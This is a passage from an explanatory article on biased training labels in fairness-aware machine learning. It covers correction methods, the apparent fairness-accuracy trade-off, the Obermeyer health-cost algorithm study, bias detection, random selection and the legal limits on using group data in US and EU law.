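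In the hiring example, the company could get the same model by training on group A's files alone, because qualified people look the same on paper in both groups. Blum and Stangl's result matters more when qualified people in the two groups look different on paper. Group B's records then show which B applicants resemble the ones who got hired, and the constraint stops the model from rejecting every B applicant.

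The constraint's success depends heavily on the assumption that the managers' prejudice affects qualified B applicants at random. Suppose the 200 whom the managers hired all came from the managers' old schools, and the files list schools. A model that accepts all qualified A applicants and only those 200 B applicants agrees with 97.5% of the records and satisfies equal opportunity on them perfectly. Training would produce this model, and the constraint would not help the other 300 qualified B applicants.

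Favouritism causes a different problem. Suppose the managers also hired 100 unqualified A applicants whose files look no different from those of the other unqualified applicants. The correct model now accepts only 450 of the 550 A applicants recorded as hired, or 82%, but all 200 B applicants recorded as hired. Closing this apparent gap makes the constrained model reject 18% of qualified B applicants.

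Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, found a worse failure in an experiment on the Adult income data. They flipped 30% of women's labels at random, in both directions, and trained models with and without a requirement to satisfy equal opportunity. The requirement lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 88.3% for women and from 80.4% to 73.0% for men. The model trained with the requirement met it by accepting nearly everyone, including 78% of the women and 84% of the men whose label should have been negative.

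The constraint can also fail when bias is repeated. Sharma and Deshpande study pipelines in which each stage adds more bias to the labels. If three rounds of selection in the hiring example each removed 5/9 of the qualified B applicants who were left, about 40 of the original 500 would be hired. The records would then contain 490 hires and 510 rejections among qualified applicants, and the constrained model would reject everyone. With two rounds, it would still accept them all.

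For models that can pass uncertain cases to a person at some penalty, Sharma and Deshpande also drop the assumption that errors are random. Under the same conditions, if the best such model satisfies equal opportunity, constrained training recovers that model's decisions on the remaining cases.

### Counting some records more than others

Reweighting leaves the labels alone but makes some of them count for more in the loss. Blum and Stangl suggest multiplying the weight of group B's positive records by a factor *Z* that brings group B's ratio of positive to negative labels up to group A's. In the hiring example,

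$$Z = \frac{450/550}{200/800} \approx 3.27$$

The 200 qualified B applicants whom the managers hired now count as about 655 people, while the 300 they rejected count as 300. The model therefore scores qualified B applicants at 655/955 = 0.69 and accepts them all.

At a cutoff of 0.5, any weight above 1.5 gives the same decisions, but the exact weight matters a great deal if the company ranks applicants for a limited number of places. Qualified A applicants still score 0.90, so they all come ahead of group B. Giving qualified B applicants the same score would take a weight of 13.5, the ratio between the two groups' odds of being hired when qualified. *Z* is smaller because it is calculated from whole groups, including unqualified applicants.

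To use *Z*, the company must believe that the groups are equally qualified and that the labels are the only problem. Blum and Stangl show that the method can fail when group B's files are also incomplete. Suppose a quarter of each group is qualified and group A's records are correct. Group B starts with 250 qualified and 750 unqualified applicants. The managers reject half of the qualified applicants, and two-thirds of the unqualified applicants' files are lost. That leaves 125 hires among 500 files, or 25%, the same as in group A. *Z* is therefore 1 and the method changes nothing, even though half of the qualified B applicants have the wrong label. Equal opportunity still works in this case if group A is large enough.

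Jiang and Nachum let an algorithm find the weights. They assume that the true labels satisfy some fairness criterion, such as demographic parity, and that the biased labels are as close to the true ones as the amount of bias allows. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It follows that

$$y_{\text{true}}(y \mid x) \propto y_{\text{bias}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda c(x,y)}$$

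where *c* expresses the fairness criterion and *λ* the amount of bias. The exponential gives the weight for each record. Jiang and Nachum prove that training on the weighted records is equivalent to training on the true labels, though with a somewhat different mix of people. Their algorithm trains a model, checks whether it accepts each group at the same rate, raises the weight on positive records of any group that falls short, and trains again.

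The company needs to know what fair labels would look like, but not how large the bias is. If the groups really differ and the company asks for demographic parity, the algorithm will keep adjusting the weights until it has removed that difference.

The assumption about closeness is also questionable. It implies that prejudice multiplies a person's odds of a positive label by a constant, which affects borderline cases most and has no effect on anyone whose true outcome is certain. The prejudiced managers rejected 60% of B applicants who were certainly qualified, so the theorem doesn't cover the hiring example. In practice the algorithm would still reach the right decisions there, since it would raise group B's weights until the acceptance rates matched.

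Jiang and Nachum tested the method on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2". They then set 10% as the target share of 2s for each corrective method and measured accuracy against the true labels.

| Training | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|
| Biased labels, no correction | 88.18% |
| Biased labels, outputs adjusted afterwards | 89.79% |
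| Biased labels, Lagrangian | 94.05% |
| Biased labels, reweighting | 96.16% |
| True labels | 97.85% |

Reweighting recovered most of the lost accuracy, and the Lagrangian method recovered more than half. But Jiang and Nachum supplied the correct share of 2s, and an employer seldom knows the comparable figure for its applicants.

### Building the error rates into training

If the company knows how often the managers made each kind of mistake, it can correct the loss directly. Wang, Liu and Levy do this with a method from earlier work on noisy labels. Let *ε* be the share of a group's qualified applicants whom the managers rejected. Because the managers never hired anyone unqualified, the corrected loss for an applicant they hired simplifies to

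$$\frac{\text{loss}(f,1) - \varepsilon\,\text{loss}(f,0)}{1-\varepsilon}$$

and the loss for an applicant they rejected stays as it was. For group B, *ε* is 0.6, so each hire contributes 2.5 times the loss for "qualified" minus 1.5 times the loss for "unqualified". Across the 200 hires, the subtracted part is 300 times the loss for "unqualified". This exactly cancels the contribution of the 300 qualified people whom the managers rejected. What remains is 500 times the loss for "qualified", the same as with correct labels.

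Wang, Liu and Levy also correct the fairness constraint, but their formula assumes that a model's decisions depend on the true label only through the recorded one. This assumption fails when the inputs reveal who is qualified. For the model that accepts every qualified applicant in the hiring example, the formula gives an acceptance rate of 62.5% for qualified applicants in group B, instead of 100%. The corrected loss doesn't need this assumption.

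They also offer a version that needs less information. It subtracts the loss from pairing one applicant's prediction with another applicant's label, which stops a model from doing well by matching the overall hiring rate. If half of each group is truly qualified, the company needs only one number per group, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates.

ProbLog4Fairness, the system by Adriaensen and colleagues, adds the label errors to the prediction instead of undoing them in the loss. In the hiring example, a neural network would estimate the chance that an applicant is qualified. A short, hand-written logic program would then multiply that estimate by the rate at which managers hire qualified applicants from the applicant's group, 0.9 for group A and 0.4 for group B. Training compares the product with the hiring records. For qualified B applicants, an estimate of 1 gives a predicted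 hiring chance of 0.4, which fits the records best, so the network learns to rate them as qualified. After training, the company discards the program and uses the network.

If the assumed error rate is wrong, both methods give the same score as long as it isn't too high.

| Assumed share of qualified B applicants whom the managers rejected | Score for a qualified B applicant |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 |
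| 10% | 0.44 |
| 20% | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.57 |
| 60% (correct) | 1.00 |

Any estimate of at least 20% is good enough for a cutoff of 0.5. With an estimate above 60%, ProbLog4Fairness still gives the right answer here because the network's estimated probability can't exceed 1. The corrected loss, if it is based on log loss, can become negative without limit, which makes training unstable. In the skills-gap world the correct rate is zero, so using a rate of 60% with either method would wrongly classify 300 people from group B as able.

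Adriaensen and colleagues explain that if training had to find the error rates as well, the answer would no longer be unique. The prejudice world, with an error rate of 60% for group B, and the skills-gap world, with no errors, fit the records equally well. Adriaensen and colleagues therefore take the rates from background knowledge, or estimate them from a small sample with both biased and correct labels. When they tried a range of assumed rates on artificial data with a true rate of 30%, the model was most accurate at the true rate, and small errors in the assumed rate reduced its accuracy only slightly.

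A second experiment used a collection of celebrity photographs in which the labels for "mouth slightly open" contain mistakes related to whether the person is smiling, whether the image is blurry and whether the person has high cheekbones. Correcting for all three causes of error at once worked much better than correcting for any one alone.

### Why the corrected model looks less accurate

Testing on old files from the same managers can mislead a company when it chooses a training objective, just as it does when it chooses inputs. In the hiring example, the correct model scores 82.5% on such a test and the model that rejects all of group B scores 87.5%, so the company would conclude that fairness lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points. But in all 350 of its supposed mistakes, the correct model accepted a qualified person whom the managers had turned away.

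Many papers present this as a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. *How to be fair?* (2024) calls the trade-off false, because researchers who assume that a dataset is biased then use the same dataset to measure both fairness and accuracy. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) similarly observes that researchers studying the trade-off have paid little attention to what their accuracy figures mean. It gives the example of loan applicants who deserved loans but were deliberately marked as likely to default.

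The measured loss in performance from treating groups equally also depends on the records. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) altered the Adult income data and measured how much precision a model lost when it had to treat groups equally. The loss shrank as the groups' rates of positive labels moved closer together. In the prejudiced record those rates are 45% and 20%, and the whole difference comes from the managers. Sharma, Koç and colleagues estimate the lowest error that any model could reach at each level of fairness, and propose the resulting curve as a benchmark for fair algorithms. If the estimates start from the prejudiced managers' hiring rates, the curve will correctly show how often a model must disagree with those managers at each level of fairness, but it won't measure how many qualified employees would be lost.

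*Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) proves that there is always an ideal dataset on which a model can be both optimally fair and optimally accurate, though the same model can show a trade-off on the biased data. An apparent loss of accuracy can therefore result from the biased data, but the proof doesn't show that it does in a particular case, since the ideal data may not resemble the real population. In the skills-gap world, the constrained model really is 5 points less accurate.

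To settle the matter, researchers need data with both kinds of label, but such data is rare. One such dataset records whether each of 856 students passed an exam and whether human annotators, reading the student's file, predicted a pass. The researchers who collected the predictions had primed the annotators to be biased against male students.

In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) trained models on the annotators' predictions using ten fairness methods, including penalties, constraints and changes to the data. The fairer models were less accurate, as usual, when scored against those predictions, but more accurate when scored against the exam results. The methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the biased labels tended to do worse on the exam results, so a company that compared methods using only the biased labels might pick a poor one.

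Adriaensen and colleagues used the same students and found the same reversal. ProbLog4Fairness beat the other corrective methods they tried when scored against the exam results, but appeared worse than them when scored against the annotators' predictions. They assumed that the rate of bias was known. A simpler program that assumed annotators never wrongly predicted a pass did better than the full one, perhaps because only 149 students had failed and the rate of that error was hard to estimate.

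These two studies share one small dataset with a deliberately induced bias, so they count as one piece of evidence. Results on artificial data support a more cautious conclusion. In *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022), a fairer decision rule looked worse than an ordinary one when judged by the biased labels, but about equally good when judged by the true outcome. The fairer rule didn't improve the decisions, as it had for the students.

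### When a constraint harms the people it should protect

The best-known objection to fairness constraints is that they can do harm when groups really do differ. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) studies a bank that lends according to credit scores. Borrowers' scores rise if they repay and fall if they default. If a constraint makes the bank lend to people who are likely to default, it can leave those people worse off than if the bank had refused them.

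Suppose that repaying a loan raises a person's score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. A loan then helps the borrower on average only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. If the bank earns €1 on each repaid loan and loses €4 on each default, it lends only to people whose chance is above 80%. A constraint that makes the bank lend to people with a 75% chance costs it money but helps them on average. If the constraint also makes the bank lend to people with a 50% chance, their scores fall by an average of 25 points.

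Liu, Dean and colleagues prove that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise a disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. In some settings, demographic parity lowers it while equal opportunity doesn't. A bank that only maximises profit never lowers it, under the mild assumption that the bank is more cautious than the borrower needs it to be. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) also raises the concern that rules a regulator might impose on a bank could hurt the group they were written for, and notes that this is counter-intuitive.

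The objection is sound, but it assumes that the bank's scores are right. Suppose the bank gives some B applicants a 50% chance of repaying because its records understate their reliability, and their real chance is 75%. The same constraint now raises their scores by an average of 12.5 points. Liu, Dean and colleagues make this reply themselves, showing that the constraints cause a decline in fewer situations when a bank underestimates a disadvantaged group. The case for a constraint is therefore stronger when the company has good evidence that its labels are biased than when it has only noticed that the groups' rates differ.

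Biased labels can also exaggerate a real difference between groups, in which case requiring equal acceptance rates overcorrects. When Adriaensen and colleagues tested this with artificial data, the methods that imposed equal rates removed the whole gap, including the real part. ProbLog4Fairness removed only the part due to biased labels, because its program contained the true rate of bias. Liu, Dean and colleagues suggest dropping the fairness criterion and choosing loans by how much they would improve the group's scores, within limits on the bank's losses. The bank would need an accurate model of what happens to borrowers after they get a loan, and it can't learn that from its record of past approvals.

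## How can biased labels be detected and replaced?

The corrections to the training objective depend on how many qualified B applicants the managers rejected, which the company's records don't show. The records look the same whether the managers were prejudiced or the groups' skills differed, so the company has to find evidence outside its records or make an assumption.

### Two opposite assumptions

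*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the qualities on which people would like to base a decision (the "construct space") from the data they have (the "observed space"). A college may want determined students, for example, but it can observe only their answers to a questionnaire about determination. In the hiring example, "qualified" belongs to the construct space and "hired" to the observed space.

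People who work with such data usually make one of two assumptions. "What you see is what you get" means that the data represent people accurately. If *d* measures how much two people differ, then for every pair of people *p* and *q*,

$$|d_{\text{construct}}(p,q) - d_{\text{observed}}(p,q)| \le \varepsilon$$

where *ε* is a small number such as 0.01. "We're all equal" means that the desired qualities have almost the same distribution in every group, whatever the data show. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) uses exact versions of both assumptions, with no allowance for small differences.

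If the managers' decisions accurately reflect ability, 450 applicants from group A and 200 from group B could do the job. If the groups are equally capable, the number who could do the job is the same in both. Both assumptions can be wrong. Suppose 500 applicants from group A and 350 from group B could do the job. The groups then differ, but the managers still turned away 150 capable people from group B.

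Some people who say "we're all equal" accept that the groups differ today, but they blame circumstances outside anyone's control, such as poor schools, and think the decision should disregard the difference. Friedler and colleagues treat this view and the belief that the groups really are equal as one assumption, because the mathematics is identical. The distinction still matters to a company looking for evidence, because a skills test could show that the groups differ but not whether an employer ought to take the difference into account.

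Outside evidence can sometimes show whether a label is biased. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study that compared speeding tickets with speeds estimated from the movement of mobile phones. Ticketing varied between neighbourhoods even after the researchers accounted for how much people were speeding. Tickets are therefore a biased label for speeding, which could not have been learned from the ticket data alone.

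Experiments are another source. In a 2020 article, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus suggest showing health workers two patient profiles that differ only in a name associated with an ethnic group (reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*). They warn that such tests can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to change as a name. The company could test its managers this way, but it would learn only how they treat applicants now, not how many of the people they rejected in the past could do the job.

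### Labels as measurements

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, recommend treating a label as a measurement that may be wrong, as social scientists do with measures of intelligence or social class. One of their examples is self-reported height on dating websites. Men and women both exaggerate their height, and men exaggerate more, so collecting more profiles doesn't correct the difference.

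Social scientists ask whether a measurement is reliable (it gives similar results when repeated) and valid (it measures what it is supposed to). Jacobs and Wallach give the example of Tim Clifford, an experienced teacher in New York whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A teacher's ability is very unlikely to change that much in a year, so the score was unreliable.

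A reliability test wouldn't expose the prejudiced managers, because their prejudice is consistent and would make them look more reliable than the careless ones. If each set of managers judged the same qualified applicants twice, with the same hiring rates and no memory of their first decision, the careless managers would contradict themselves on 2 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 45.5% of applicants. The prejudiced managers would contradict themselves on 18% of A applicants and 48% of B applicants, or 33% overall.

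The company therefore needs to test validity, which Jacobs and Wallach divide into seven aspects. A label has content validity if it reflects everything relevant and nothing else, and discriminant validity if it doesn't vary with something it shouldn't, such as race. It has predictive validity if it predicts related facts that played no part in producing it, and convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same quality.

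Agreement between measures is reassuring only if they don't share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS scores would probably agree with other risk scores that use arrests to measure crime, even if arrests are a poor measure of it. Similarly, if the company asked a second panel with the same prejudice to judge its old files, the two panels' hiring rates would match and both would be wrong.

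### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

The best-known case of label bias comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that helped health systems choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied such algorithms to about 200 million Americans a year.

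The study covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used patients' insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to produce a risk score for the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the developers had trained the algorithm to predict the total cost of each patient's care. It predicted cost well for both Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients' care cost an average of $5,147 the following year, and white patients' care cost $4,995. In the top 5%, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. The algorithm was therefore close to calibrated by group, the standard that ordinary training tends to meet.

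Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the scores with medical records. At the cutoff for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. These measurements matter because they are less affected than a count of diagnoses by how often someone sees a doctor.

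This happened because Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that many faced other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare. Distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudices may also have contributed. Cost therefore measures access to care as well as illness, which is a failure of content validity. Even a model that predicted cost perfectly would have scored Black patients below equally sick white patients.

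To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally healthy. In the simulation, the Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models with the same method and without using race, changing only the label. "Avoidable cost" means the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table shows how much of each outcome occurred among the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

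| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted the label it was trained on better than the other models did, so a developer who judged them by how well they predicted cost would have kept the one trained on cost. Training on chronic conditions instead nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group with the highest scores.

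Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those the new model predicted would be sickest.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem, calculating that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers then suggested keeping the inputs and training process but replacing the label with an index that combined cost and health. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Because only the label changed, this is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias.

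The new label, a count of chronic conditions, misses illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed, so it may still understate the needs of people with poor access to care. The programme was also based on the assumption that the sickest patients would benefit most. To check that, the hospital would have to compare similar patients with and without the extra help.

### Health risk models since 2019

Obermeyer's study describes one product as it was a decade ago, but some of the same practices continued. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost*, a 2024 paper on Medicaid (the public insurance for people with low incomes), notes that outreach programmes typically used models trained to predict high costs to choose patients.

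Others have changed the label. UC Davis Health in California built a model that predicts hospital admissions and emergency visits over the next 12 months. According to *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (2025), the model's developers compared predicted with actual visits by race, gender and location. This comparison is a useful check on the model but not on the label, since the cost algorithm passed a similar one between predicted and actual cost. If some patients stay away from hospital because they can't get there, the number of visits will also understate their needs. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) includes the missing question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate stand-in for patients' outcomes or needs.

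Cost can be the right label for another purpose. Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older Americans, adjusts payments based on patients' expected costs. Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues (2026), in *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare*, therefore trained a model to predict one-year costs. But past spending may differ from what patients ought to receive. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* describes two algorithms that aim for "fair spending targets", which someone has to choose, instead of simply reproducing past spending.

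### Statistical warning signs

Obermeyer and colleagues needed a second measure of health to find the bias. Ceccon and colleagues propose a warning sign that a developer can calculate from the recorded labels alone. They expect label bias to make positive and negative cases harder to tell apart in the disadvantaged group.

Their measure, the "separation difference", is based on AUC. Write AUC(A, B) for the chance that a random positive case from group A scores above a random negative case from group B. The separation difference is

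$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\text{AUC}(A,A) - \text{AUC}(B,B) + \text{AUC}(A,B) - \text{AUC}(B,A)\Big]$$

A value above zero means the model separates cases better for group A. In the prejudiced record, a model that can tell the groups apart gives qualified applicants scores of 0.90 or 0.40 and everyone else zero. If ties count as half, the four chances are 0.955, 0.813, 1 and 0.909, so the separation difference is 0.12. The table compares this with other versions of the example.

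| Managers' behaviour | Do the files reveal group? | Separation difference |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | Yes | 0 |
| Prejudiced | Yes | 0.12 |
| Prejudiced | No | 0 |
| No prejudice, but a real skills gap | Yes | 0.12 |
| Prejudiced, but hired the 200 B applicants from their old schools | Yes, and they list schools | −0.02 |

The measure is correctly unaffected by carelessness, but it gives the same warning for prejudice and for a real skills gap. It also misses prejudice if the files don't reveal each person's group, because the two halves of the formula then cancel. In the last row, the managers' favouritism makes their decisions about group B perfectly predictable. The result is slightly negative, which would suggest a bias against group A.

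Ceccon and colleagues tested the separation difference by flipping labels, as in their other experiments. It rose as they flipped more labels in nearly all their datasets, but barely changed in Compas. Weak proxies may be part of the reason, although the measure also rose in Folktables, where the proxies are about as weak. Ceccon and colleagues give no threshold for too much bias, and they acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data about groups that differ. The measure can therefore help a developer decide which datasets to investigate, but it can't establish that the labels are wrong.

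When a developer has several possible labels, Obermeyer and colleagues propose training a model on each and checking whether the same share of Black patients ends up in the high-risk group. A large difference shows that the choice of label matters, but it doesn't show which label is better.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) tries to answer that second question with AEquity, a measure based on how learnable each group's data are. AEquity differed between Black and white patients by 0.47 among those predicted to have high total costs, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero among those predicted to have many active chronic conditions. The paper therefore favours chronic conditions as the label, as the earlier study did. This reasoning assumes that a good label selects patients who are alike in both groups,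 a limited form of "we're all equal". The result was also less clear among low-risk patients, where the groups differed significantly on every label.

### Choosing a replacement

A replacement label has to provide information about the people the old decisions excluded. In the hiring example, the most important are the 300 B applicants with strong files whom the managers rejected. All of them could do the job if the managers were prejudiced, and none could if there was a real skills gap. The table shows how many of them each label would count as able, assuming the new labels contain no prejudice of their own.

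| Label | If the managers were prejudiced | If there was a skills gap |
|---|---|---|
| Managers' old decisions | 0 | 0 |
| Later performance of people hired | No data | No data |
| Blind reading of the same files | 300 | 300 |
| Blind skills test | 300 | 0 |
| Performance after random selection | 300 | 0 |

Employees' later performance is often the cheapest replacement, because many employers already record it. But the company has to wait for the results, and selective labels mean that it learns nothing about people it never hired. The ratings may also be prejudiced, since Obermeyer and colleagues note that race and gender biases affect supervisors' ratings as well as hiring decisions. If supervisors rated 90% of A employees and 60% of B employees as good even though all were equally good, a model would learn a gap of 30 percentage points due to prejudice, compared with the 50-point gap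 in the managers' decisions.

Numerical results such as sales don't require a supervisor's opinion, but they can measure the wrong thing. An employee with a poor sales territory may sell less than an equally able colleague. Many American school districts have judged teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. Jacobs and Wallach describe Sarah Wysocki, who received a low score from such a system despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents.

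Blind ratings cost more, because the company has to pay people to judge old applications again without knowing each applicant's group. Names are easy to hide, but the redaction experiments showed that subtler signs of gender can remain. Raters may also undervalue experience that is more common in group B. Even fair raters can't recover information that the files leave out, such as a missing skill that managers might have discovered in an interview.

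A skills test can supply that information if the tasks resemble the job and the graders don't know who did them. The company has to design the test and persuade rejected applicants to take it, and those who agree may differ from those who refuse. The test may also be biased. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT, an American college admissions test, worked differently for African American students.

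Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small group of people and using it to compare models, even if the group is too small to train on. Suppose the company gives an accurate test to 100 randomly chosen applicants from the original example. The model that accepts every qualified applicant will judge all 100 correctly. The model that rejects all of group B, which looked better on the managers' records, will judge 75 correctly, give or take about four.

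A small sample can also provide the error rate that the corrected loss needs. If the company tests 100 of the 800 rejected B applicants, it should find about 37 or 38 qualified people. This implies that the managers rejected about 300 qualified B applicants and hired 200, an error rate of 60%. Chance would typically move this estimate by only about 3 percentage points.

If the company can't test anyone, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also suggest working out how strong an assumption it needs. Suppose *m* of the 300 rejected B applicants with strong files could do the job. Accepting all 500 B applicants with strong files would be right in 200 + *m* cases, and rejecting them all would be right in 300 − *m*, so accepting them is more accurate if *m* is above 50. The company therefore needs to believe that prejudice explains more than a sixth of the rejections, not all of them. This calculation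 treats hiring the wrong person and missing the right one as equally bad.

### Combining several measures

Ceccon and colleagues recommend looking for several possible labels and choosing among them with help from people who know the field. A company can also combine the labels. Averaging reduces independent random errors, as it did with Goldberg's psychologists, but consistent errors cancel out only if some favour the group and others disfavour it.

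Suppose a supervisor's rating understates B employees' performance by 10 points out of 100, customer reviews by 6 and a skills test by 2. The average of the three understates it by 6, which is better than the supervisor's rating alone but worse than the test alone. Combining measures therefore helps most when each has a different flaw and nobody knows which is best.

Combining several measures can also make a label more complete. Jacobs and Wallach note that income alone would misrepresent the social position of a wealthy artist who earns little, so a good measure should also include wealth, education and occupation. The main difficulties are collecting the extra data and agreeing on how much each part should count. Those weights reflect a judgement about what matters, which the model will reproduce. The combined health index removed all but 16% of the measured bias, but cost was still part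 of the label.

### Selecting some people at random

None of these methods shows how the people a company normally rejects would perform in the job. To learn that, the company has to hire some of them. If it lets managers choose the exceptions, they may pick people who impressed them for reasons missing from the files, and selection will distort the results again. Choosing at random avoids this by deliberately creating the kind of variation that Cowgill's inconsistent screeners introduced by accident.

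Suppose the company receives another 1,000 applicants from group B with the same abilities, and its managers again choose 200 of them. The company then hires 40 of the remaining 800 at random. Each of these 40 people had a 1 in 20 chance of being chosen, so each one's result stands for 20 people. If *y* is 1 for an employee who can do the job and *π* is that person's chance of selection, then

$$\text{estimated number able} = \sum_{\text{people hired}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

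About 15 of the 40 would succeed, which gives an estimate of 200 + 15/0.05 = 500. Random variation would typically move this estimate by about 60. The formula works only if everyone has some chance of being hired, because no weight can make up for people who are never hired.

The drawback is that about 25 of the 40 couldn't do the job. The company could reduce that number by choosing at random only among rejected applicants with strong files. Hiring even ten of them would distinguish between the two extreme explanations, since all ten would succeed if the managers were prejudiced and none would if there was a skills gap. But the company would then learn nothing about applicants with weak files. A short paid trial would also be cheaper than a permanent job, though it would reveal less about long-term performance.

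Random selection corrects the bias in who gets a label, but the labels themselves can still be inaccurate. If a prejudiced supervisor rates the 40 new employees, the ratings will reflect that prejudice. The company should therefore also use blind or objective assessment where it can, and avoid telling supervisors which employees it chose at random.

In other fields, random selection may harm the people selected. A bank that lends at random learns who would have repaid, but some borrowers will default and damage their credit records. Police who search people at random get a fairer estimate of how many carry contraband, but most of the people they search will be innocent. In such cases, a small test or an independent survey may be a better way to check the labels, even if it measures the true outcome less directly.

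## Which of these remedies does the law allow?

Most of the remedies need data on applicants' groups at some stage, but the law restricts decisions that depend on group. Employers in the United States and the European Union can generally adopt a better test for all applicants, and can usually check the test's results by group. The legal risk is greatest when an applicant's group affects the decision about that applicant. The law is least settled on methods that use group data only while training the model.

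### Two kinds of discrimination

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US federal law against discrimination at work, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) describes the two forms of discrimination that courts recognise. Disparate treatment is intentional, as when an employer bases a decision on race or deliberately uses a proxy for it. Disparate impact occurs when a practice looks neutral but disadvantages a group without justification.

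If the company's model takes group as an input and scores qualified B applicants lower because of it, those applicants could claim disparate treatment. If the company removes group from the inputs and the model relies on sports clubs instead, disparate impact is the more likely claim.

The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma or a pass in an intelligence test, which excluded more Black applicants although neither was significantly related to doing the job well. Congress wrote the rule into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, sets out the three steps of a case:

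1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of racial or ethnic origin. It doesn't require intent, and employers can justify it only in a few narrow cases. Indirect discrimination means using an apparently neutral rule that puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

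The choice of label can lead to indirect discrimination. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, a model trained on that label will disadvantage them even if they do the job better.

### Where each remedy uses group data

To correct the record of its managers' prejudiced decisions, the company has to know how often they rejected qualified applicants from each group, which it can't calculate without group data. A rule against treating people differently by group can therefore make it harder to correct past discriminatory decisions.

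| Where the company uses group data | Remedies | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | A better label, a rubric or a more accurate test for everyone | Lowest |
| Testing | Comparing acceptance rates, estimating the managers' error rates | Usually low, but EU law restricts the use of sensitive data |
| Training | Fairness constraints, reweighting, a corrected loss | Unsettled |
| Each decision | Group as an input, separate cutoffs | Highest |

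US employment law is especially strict about separate cutoffs. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores or "use different cutoff scores" on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A court would have to decide whether a model counts as such a test, but an engineer who sets a different cutoff for each group is doing very nearly what the statute describes.

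In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better than others. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. Some lawyers distinguish changing results once the winners are known from designing a fairer test beforehand. The main legal argument for methods that use group membership only in training rests on that distinction.

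### Using group only in training

Lipton and colleagues call these methods "disparate learning processes". During training, the algorithm uses each person's group membership to adjust the model and bring the groups' acceptance rates closer together. The finished model doesn't take group membership as an input, so two people with identical files always get the same score.

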